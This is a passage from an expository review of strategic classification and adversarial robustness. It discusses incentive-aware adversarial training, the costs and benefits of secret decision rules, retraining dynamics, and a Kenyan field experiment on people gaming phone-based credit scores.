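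| the right decision (z = y) | 0 | 0 |

If people want the wrong decision, this is the earlier worst-case loss, in which an attacker can move every message by a fixed distance. If everyone wants acceptance, the extra term raises every score by 2 × ‖w‖, and an unpenalised constant can cancel that increase, as in Brückner and Scheffer's linear case.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the case of aligned interests on 290 shoppers' ratings of coats. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the classifier would get their earlier ratings right. The new loss improved accuracy over the ordinary hinge loss by 6.4% with 24 earlier ratings per shopper and by 5.7% with 12. The gains were smaller when shoppers chose their changes with a different loss function from the learner's. The simulated shoppers knew the classifier completely and solved an optimisation problem to choose their profiles, so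 real shoppers would probably help the classifier less.

### Attackers who want particular errors

A classifier with many labels can make many kinds of error, and an attacker may want only some of them. Someone who tampers with road signs may gain more from making a classifier read "stop" as "yield" than "no left turn" as "right turn only". A seller may want a worn item to be classified as new but never the reverse. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) builds such motives into adversarial training, which normally prepares a network for any error.

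They describe a motive by a table u. The entry u(y, y′) is a number from 0 to 1, and it is what the attacker gains when the network gives label y′ to an input whose correct label is y. The learner chooses a set U of tables that it considers plausible and trains the network f as follows:

choose f to minimise the largest value, over every u in U, of
the average loss when the attacker makes the allowed change that u rewards most

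If U contains every possible table, this is the same as adversarial training. One of those tables gives the attacker a gain of 1 for every wrong label. An attacker with this table causes an error whenever any allowed change can cause one, so preparing for the worst attacker in U means preparing for this one. If U contains only a table of zeros and the attacker makes no change, the result is ordinary training. For any set in between, the lowest achievable error rate lies between the lowest rates for these two cases, although a network trained in practice may not reach it.

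A large set doesn't have to slow training. Suppose the learner expects attackers who want to change an image's broad category, for instance from dog to truck. One table assigns a reward to every change of this kind, and a network that resists an attacker with that table also resists attackers who want only some of those changes.

Like standard adversarial training, the method limits how large a change can be instead of assigning it a cost. It therefore models what attackers want but not whether an attack is worth its cost.

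### How much a known motive helps

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, with dashes for combinations they didn't report.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacker wants a different category | Attacker wants another label in the same category | Attacker wants any error |
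|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| against changes of category | 85.1% | 73.4% | – | 33.4% |
| against changes within a category | 78.9% | – | 52.5% | 40.7% |

When attackers wanted to change the category, training with that knowledge raised accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. When they wanted a change within the category, it helped less, and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. A network confuses a cat with a dog much more easily than a dog with a truck, so most attacks on an adversarially trained network already stay within the category. A learner that prepares only for those attacks still has to handle most of the difficult cases. The small fall on unaltered images may also be due to chance, since adversarial training of the same network scored 81.7% in another experiment in the same paper.

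Knowing an attacker's motive helps a classifier more when the motive rules out more errors. The classes in CIFAR-100 fall into 20 categories, so almost every wrong label belongs to a different category. Knowing that attackers want to change the category therefore rules out very little, and this knowledge raised ResNet18's accuracy against them only from 25.6% to 26.2%. In a separate test, where attackers wanted one particular wrong label for each class, knowing those labels raised accuracy from 50.5% to 76.4%.

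One set of results makes the method look better than it is. On German road signs, a ResNet18 trained against changes within a type of sign scored 64.9% against attackers who wanted such changes, compared with 55.4% for adversarial training. It also scored higher against attackers who wanted any error, 61.7% to 53.9%, which is suspicious because adversarial training prepares for those attackers. Ehrenberg and colleagues had used the batch size (the number of images per training step) that worked best for each method. When both methods used the same batch size, the new method's scores fell to 57.0% and 54.9%, so most of its advantage depended on the smaller batches.

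### When the learner guesses the wrong motive

On CIFAR-10, training against changes of category gains 6.0 percentage points over adversarial training if attackers want such changes, as the learner assumes, and loses 12.1 if they want any error. If every image were attacked, the assumption would have to be right for about two thirds of them for this narrower training to come out ahead. But most systems also see unaltered images, on which the narrower training does better. Even if all attackers want any error, the narrower training beats adversarial training as long as they alter fewer than about 30% of images. Below about 19%, ordinary training beats both. These figures treat all errors as equally serious.

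The loss is greater if attackers want exactly the changes that training did not cover. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on VGG, another image network. After training against changes of category, its accuracy was 23.8% when attackers wanted changes within a category, compared with 46.4% after adversarial training. The opposite mistake reduced accuracy less, from 56.8% to 48.5%. If it is unclear which of the two motives attackers have, it is therefore safer to train against changes within a category, which are harder to resist.

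The learner can also hedge by training against randomly chosen motives part of the time. When attackers wanted one particular label for each class, hedging kept some of the benefit of a correct guess even if 80% of the training used random motives. But when the guess was as wrong as possible, adversarial training did better no matter how much the learner hedged.

Past attacks can help a learner guess attackers' motives. If the attacks had targeted an ordinary network, the labels it gave to the altered images were enough to reconstruct the motives in full. An adversarially trained network resists many attacks, so its errors are less informative. When attackers had one target label for each class, only 54% of the network's errors matched the target, though this was still enough to recover 90% of the targets. Comparing the changes made to the images with simulated attacks recovered all the targets,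 but the learner would need the original images.

### Using the learner's own losses

A learner usually knows more about which errors would harm it than about what attackers want. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, had already argued that only some errors are valuable to attackers, but they use a table of the harm each error does to the learner, and train a network specifically to resist the harmful ones.

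Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply this to larger networks in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and chooses the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, they can prove, with high confidence, that no change below a certain length would cause a harmful error. In one CIFAR-10 test, an error counted as harmful only if it mistook one specific class for one other. Their method gave this guarantee for 92.4% of the images in the first class, compared with 58.0% for the best method that treated all errors alike. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

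The harm an error does to the learner doesn't reliably show whether attackers want to cause it. Xin and colleagues treat a zero in the table as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that error, but an attacker may gain a lot from an error that does the learner little harm. An error may also do the learner a lot of harm without benefiting any attacker. In their test on skin lesions, calling a malignant lesion benign counts as ten times as bad as calling a benign one malignant, yet it is hard to see who would alter an image to make a malignant lesion look benign.

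### When the motive is unknown

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) considers a learner that knows which attributes people can change but may not know what those people want. Its model also allows for improvement, as when a driver adds safety features to a car to get cheaper insurance and becomes less likely to make a claim.

Góis and colleagues recommended predicting an outcome only from its causes. Kühne and colleagues show that a learner can often do better by also using effects that people can alter only by changing the outcome itself. An insurer predicting whether someone has a disease could use smoking, which is a cause, and a blood test that the person can influence only by preventing or treating the disease, but not self-reported symptoms. The insurer should also include anything else that affects the blood test, such as age, to help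 interpret the result.

They prove that this larger set of attributes is at least as good as the causes alone when the person has one of two motives. The person may want the prediction to be as wrong as possible, like the attacker in adversarial training, or may want a high or low prediction and weigh that against the burden of each change, like an applicant. With other motives, the causes alone can be better, though the worst-case limit on the learner's error still holds.

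Kühne and colleagues tested this on a laboratory device that shines coloured light past a row of sensors. A simulated opponent chose from up to 49 ways of altering two of the sensors to lower the average prediction. It could shift the prediction substantially only when the predictor used every sensor, and that predictor had the largest errors when the opponent had many options. The device's incomplete published causal map would have led the researchers to leave out two useful sensors. A method that chose sensors from the training data, without using the map, kept both and had the lowest error in nearly every setting.

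## What happens when costs or knowledge are misjudged

A learner can be right about what people want but misjudge what they know about its rule or what a change costs them. In Hardt and colleagues' model, applicants read a published rule and find the lowest-cost way to satisfy it, and the college knows their costs. In practice, many lenders keep their rules private, and no one publishes what it costs applicants to make their applications look better.

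### Guessing a secret rule

Borrowers who can't see a scoring rule try to work it out from friends' experiences and advice online. In Germany, a project crowdsourced data to reconstruct the secret credit score SCHUFA. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study how this guessing affects a learner that has designed its rule to account for gaming but keeps it secret. Each applicant sees some earlier applicants and the decisions they received, estimates the rule from those, and responds as if the estimate were correct.

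price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the actual rule

If the price is positive, the learner would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

In the book example, homes with at least 50 books are qualified, each book costs 0.02 and acceptance is worth 2. A cut-off of 149 books classifies every home correctly if everyone knows it. Suppose instead that the college keeps the cut-off secret and families have to guess it.

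| Cut-off families believe in | Who gets in | Qualified homes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 149 books (correct) | those that had at least 50 | none |
| 155 books | those that had at least 56 | those with 50 to 55 |
| 145 books | those that had at least 149 | those with 50 to 148 |

If families guess the cut-off six books too high, a few are deterred because they think they can't afford to reach it. Guessing four books too low does far more harm, because nearly every qualified family buys enough books to reach 145 and is then rejected. The guessed rule and the real one differ for only four numbers of books, but gaming has moved almost everyone to one of those numbers. A cautious family would buy a few extra books, but the basic model doesn't allow for this.

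Keeping the rule secret rather than publishing it can change a decision only from acceptance to rejection, because someone who couldn't manage the changes needed to satisfy the real rule can't satisfy it by following a wrong guess either. The price of opacity is therefore the share of qualified people whom secrecy keeps out, minus the share of unqualified people it keeps out.

Keeping the rule secret increases the error rate whenever it changes more than twice as many decisions as the published rule would get wrong. For example, suppose the published rule would make errors on 5% of applicants, and secrecy changes the decision for 12%. At most 5% can be corrections, so at least 7% are new errors, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

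### When secrecy helps

The same reasoning supports keeping a spam filter secret. If only spammers react to the filter, a wrong guess about it can keep out only spammers, so the price of opacity can't be positive. It can also be negative for applicants if the rule is too lenient. With a published cut-off of 60 books, every family gets in, including those that started with fewer than 50. If the cut-off is secret and families believe it is 58, everyone who started with fewer than 60 gets rejected. That corrects the decision for the 50 starting numbers from 0 to 49 but makes it wrong for the ten from 50 to 59.

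Uncertainty may also discourage gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, note that applicants who dislike risk will spend less on changes if they aren't sure what the rule rewards. This protection lasts only while the rule stays secret, and a patient attacker who can query a filter can learn a good deal about it.

In lending simulations, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the decision rule secret made it less accurate. They used 20,222 loan requests from the American platform Prosper, treating its risk scores as the correct labels and letting borrowers change six features, such as the amount requested. The learner used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. When borrowers knew the rule, its accuracy was about the same as that of an ordinary linear classifier on unaltered data, which got 84% right. When each borrower had seen only a few earlier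 decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points lower, because many borrowers changed their features in the right direction but stopped just short of the decision boundary.

When borrowers had few examples to learn from, about half of the qualified borrowers who would have got a loan under the published rule did not get one. Ghalme and colleagues also let borrowers learn from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One qualified borrower, whose contacts had nearly all been rejected, changed an application that would have succeeded and was turned down. Another made unnecessary changes.

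The comparison puts secrecy at a disadvantage in one respect, because the learner raises its standard expecting qualified borrowers to meet it, then withholds the information they need to do so. If borrowers learned nothing and changed nothing, the learner could keep the ordinary classifier secret and still get 84% right. Ghalme and colleagues also consider a learner that knows exactly how applicants will guess and can choose its rule accordingly. The comparison is strong evidence against combining a gaming-resistant rule with partial secrecy, but weaker evidence against secrecy in general.

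### Groups that learn different things

Borrowers whose friends have all submitted similar applications learn little about how a lender would treat a different application. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) model groups that see only their own members' scores. The learner scores people with a weighted sum of features, choosing the weights to raise everyone's true quality as much as possible. People estimate the weights from their peers' scores and change only the features that those scores give them information about. The rule that best serves the learner's aim can still make one group worse off.

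Suppose savings and income contribute equally to a borrower's ability to repay. Everyone in group A has the same income, so they can learn only how savings affect the score. In group B, every three extra units of income come with one unit less of savings, so members learn only how the score changes along that line. Changes cost group B a tenth as much as group A. If the total size of the weights is limited, the rule that produces the most improvement overall has weights of −1 for savings and 6 for income, before scaling to meet the limit. Group B learns that moving along its line towards higher income raises the score. Group A learns that savings lower the score, so its members save less and become less able to repay.

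A weight of zero on savings would leave group A unharmed and give up only about 1% of the total improvement. The example depends on the large difference in costs. Bechavod and colleagues prove that every group can improve if the groups have similar costs or little information in common. How much information the groups share also limits how unequal their improvements can be.

In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model applicants who receive a noisy signal of the decision rule. If applicants take the signal at face value, the noise can do more harm to the better-off group, which has lower costs, and the gap between groups can grow without limit.

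A simple case with one feature shows why. Let the true reward per unit of change be b, let the noise in people's estimate of it have variance σ², and let a change of size d cost c × d²/2. People who trust their estimate gain, on average:

(b² − σ²) / (2c)

Once σ² is larger than b², applicants lose by responding, and those with a low cost c lose most because they make the largest changes. Applicants who correctly discount a noisy signal respond less, and Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap between groups then stays bounded. Publishing the rule removes the noise but not the difference in costs.

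### Choosing a rule when costs are unknown

The college also has to guess how much each book costs families. A cut-off of 149 is right if each book costs 0.02. If a book really costs 0.015, families can buy up to 133, and every home that started with at least 16 gets in. If it costs 0.025, they can buy only 79, and homes that started with 50 to 69 stay out.

| Cut-off | Wrong decisions at 0.015 per book | Wrong decisions at 0.02 | Wrong decisions at 0.025 |
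|---|---|---|---|
| 149 books | 34 starting numbers | none | 20 |
| 156 books | 27 | 7 | 27 |

If the college knows only that the cost lies in this range and must choose once, 156 gives the smallest worst case. But it is the wrong choice at the cost the college thinks most likely. Worst-case training involves the same trade-off, except that the uncertainty there is about how people will alter a message rather than about their costs.

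A college that admits students every year can instead infer the cost of buying books from its admission rate, provided it knows how many books families had before they started buying. If those numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 199, a cut-off of 149 will admit 92% of families at a cost of 0.015 per book, 75% at 0.02 and 65% at 0.025. In a 2018 model by Dong and colleagues, the learner similarly knows neither people's costs nor their preferences and learns from how they respond to a series of rules.

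### Learning when only altered features are visible

Learning from responses is harder when the learner never sees applicants' original attributes and the applicants don't come from a stable population. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, assume that the learner knows which changes applicants can make. The learner publishes a rule, sees one applicant's altered attributes, learns the correct decision and may then revise the rule.

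Suppose a college is choosing among ten rules, each of which accepts a different certificate. An applicant with no certificate can get any one of them, but nobody can swap one certificate for another. One of the ten rules makes no mistakes once applicants respond, though the college doesn't know which. Applicants without a certificate must be qualified, since they could get in under any of the ten, including the one that makes no mistakes.

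The standard method is to follow the majority of the remaining rules and discard any that prove wrong. Without gaming, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so ten rules allow at most three mistakes. Here, nine of the ten rules reject any given certificate, so the majority rejects every certificate. An applicant without a certificate can't get in, which is a mistake. But all ten rules would have admitted that person, so the college has no rule to discard and can repeat the mistake forever.

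Accepting one certificate at a time does better, but a mistake may then rule out only the rule the college just tried. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if some applicant can reach Δ other sets of attributes, no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, which is nine in the example. Their method makes at most Δ × ln(number of rules) mistakes, up to a constant factor. It still works if the learner's list of possible changes includes some that applicants can't make. The learner therefore doesn't need exact costs, but its list must include every change they can make.

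Randomness helps if the college draws a rule and announces it before the applicant responds. Over many rounds, the college's average number of errors then approaches that of the best fixed rule, even when someone hostile chooses the order in which applicants arrive. If applicants instead respond to the probabilities and the college draws the rule afterwards, the college can make at least Δ/2 times as many errors as the best fixed rule.

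### When retraining settles

Many companies retrain whenever the data change instead of estimating adversaries' costs and knowledge. In performative prediction, a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. An optimal model, which performs best when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce, corresponds to the learner's best first move in a Stackelberg game.

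Anagnostides and colleagues restate a condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Retraining settles on a stable model if:

ρ = L × β / α < 1

L is how far the data can move when the model's weights change by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or weights move, and α measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the distance at least halves every round, but at 0.99 it is only guaranteed to shrink by 1%. Retraining can fail to settle even at ρ = 1. Just above 1, finding a close approximation to a stable model by any method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A stronger penalty on large weights raises α and can bring ρ below 1, but it may also remove the useful stable models.

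Frankel and Kartik's example shows both outcomes. Retraining settled at a weight of 0.68 because, near it, a small change in one round's weight changes the next round's by only 0.64 times as much. If gaming ability had ten times the variance, the next round's change would be 1.2 times as large, and retraining would end up alternating between weights of 0.89 and 0.11, with the average squared error alternating between 6.2 and 0.79. A learner that allowed for gaming would choose a weight of 0.32 and keep the error at 0.57.

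In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated a learner that predicts a number from three behaviours. The most informative behaviour is also the easiest to change. After each round, the learner retrained on the data from all earlier rounds.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
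| retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| allows for responses, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| allows for responses, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| wrong costs, then retrained twice | 10.7 | 2.5 |

In one example, the learner assumed that the costs of changing behaviour were twice their true size and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. It still avoided nearly all of the damage, and two rounds of retraining removed most of the rest. When the learner retrained only on the latest round, its weights swung between high and low and never settled. Björkegren and colleagues chose the example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the failure isn't typical.

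### People who don't respond perfectly

Most of these models assume that everyone finds the best response and carries it out exactly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt questioned that assumption in 2021 and proposed modeling responses as noisy instead. The book example illustrates two reasons to take their objection seriously.

If every family responds perfectly to a cut-off of 149 books, none will report between 50 and 148, and a large number will report exactly 149. If real applicants responded this way, their data would show the same gap and spike. People who misread the rule, buy too few books or add some to be safe would partly fill the gap and shrink the spike.

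Assuming that everyone responds perfectly also makes some rules look more stable than they are. In the book example, every cut-off from 100 to 149 was a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose 1% of families never respond and the rest respond perfectly. At a cut-off of 120, the college sees some rejected homes with 50 to 119 books, all of them qualified. Retraining lowers the cut-off to 50 to let them in. The other families then stop at 50 books, so the college has to raise the cut-off again, and no cut-off is stable any more.

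### A field experiment in Kenya

The best direct test of these assumptions comes from Nairobi. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them according to what it recorded. The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders use phone data to score borrowers. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app predicted characteristics such as income and intelligence.

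In some weeks of the experiment, participants got a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In the last part, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, having a high income. Some faced an ordinary prediction rule and others a "strategy-robust" one that took these measurements into account. The researchers gave some participants the exact formula and a calculator for it, and told others only the target and the reward.

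In the usual quadratic cost model, changing a behaviour by d costs c × d²/2, so a reward of one cent per action should produce 1/c extra actions a week.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

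People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Changes in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to rewards, as expected if the cost of a change rises with the square of its size, though people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

For income, the ordinary rule subtracted 0.395 cents from the payment per text sent and added 0.065 cents per text received. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents per text sent, ignored texts received, and kept most of the weight on calls. The next table gives the typical error in a weekly payment, averaged over all the characteristics.

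| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| data from weeks with no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| prediction for a published rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| result with the formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| result with the formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The published robust rule, which allows for gaming, had an error 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule, so it avoided more than half of that increase. The difference in error between the two published rules was statistically significant for all characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

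Secrecy worked better in Nairobi than in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations. The robust rule was about 11% less accurate when published than when secret. When participants didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes went against what the rule rewarded, while 75% went in the rewarded direction when the formula was published. The main difference from the Prosper simulation is that nobody in Nairobi had to change anything to receive the right payment, whereas qualified applicants facing a raised cut-off must change something to be accepted. Secrecy also had to last only a few weeks in Nairobi, and participants had few earlier decisions to learn from.

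The predictions for published rules test the assumption that people respond perfectly. The prediction was close for the robust rule but far too pessimistic for the ordinary rule, whose error rose to $4.64 rather than the predicted $7.78. People moved in the right direction but much less effectively than the model predicted. The model ranked the rules well but was poor at predicting how badly a manipulable one would do. Much of the robust rule's advantage came from allowing for differences in how much people game. A version that left out the unexplained part of those differences predicted losses no better than assuming that nobody would change. This supports Frankel and Kartik's view that the harm comes from some people gaming more than others.

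The experiment is good evidence that people respond to published rules and that measured costs are useful, but it is weaker evidence of what a bank's customers would do over several years with a real loan at stake. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between people in income and intelligence. The rules used at most three behaviours, and the stakes were a few dollars. Nobody could raise their income in a week to satisfy the app, so the experiment measured gaming and not improvement.

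### How accurate the costs have to be

Few learners can run an experiment like this, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The predictions were poor. They implied a cost of 3.8 for texts sent and 5.4 for calls made, while the measured costs were 0.035 and 0.48 (online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The two implied costs were in the right order, but the one for texts was too high by a factor of about 100.

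In simulations, a published rule for income had an error of $3.64 when it used the survey costs, compared with $3.59 when it used measured costs and $3.88 for the ordinary rule. The survey costs therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs gave. For intelligence, the survey costs gave no improvement, but measured costs reduced the error by only about a cent. Rough costs can evidently help when they steer a learner away from the behaviours that are easiest to fake, which fits the earlier simulation with wrong costs. Errors in the costs do more harm with a hard cut-off, because everyone who tries to reach it ends up at the same point.

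Retraining would have been an unreliable substitute for the robust rule. In simulations with the Nairobi data, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When the rule was used to predict intelligence, it eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

### Gaming outside the laboratory

Real cases don't all support the same model. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. This fraudster resembles the attacker in Lowd and Meek's model, who learns a secret rule by testing it. The lender's secrecy delayed the attack, but the attack came all at once, which would have left the lender little chance to retrain.

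People also react to rules that they only suspect. After Indonesian officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, people understated their ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey to look poorer. They could give a false answer at almost no cost, without getting rid of a television, so a model based on the price of televisions would have badly misjudged the cost of looking poorer.

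In Colombia, local officials who ran a welfare programme learned the formula that decided who could join it. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. This supports the assumption that people exploit a rule once they know it, but models of a lone applicant leave out the officials.

Enforcement can reveal how it works. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the inspectors worked and get around the ban more effectively. A learner that tries a series of rules to discover people's costs runs the same risk, since each rule reveals something about the learner.
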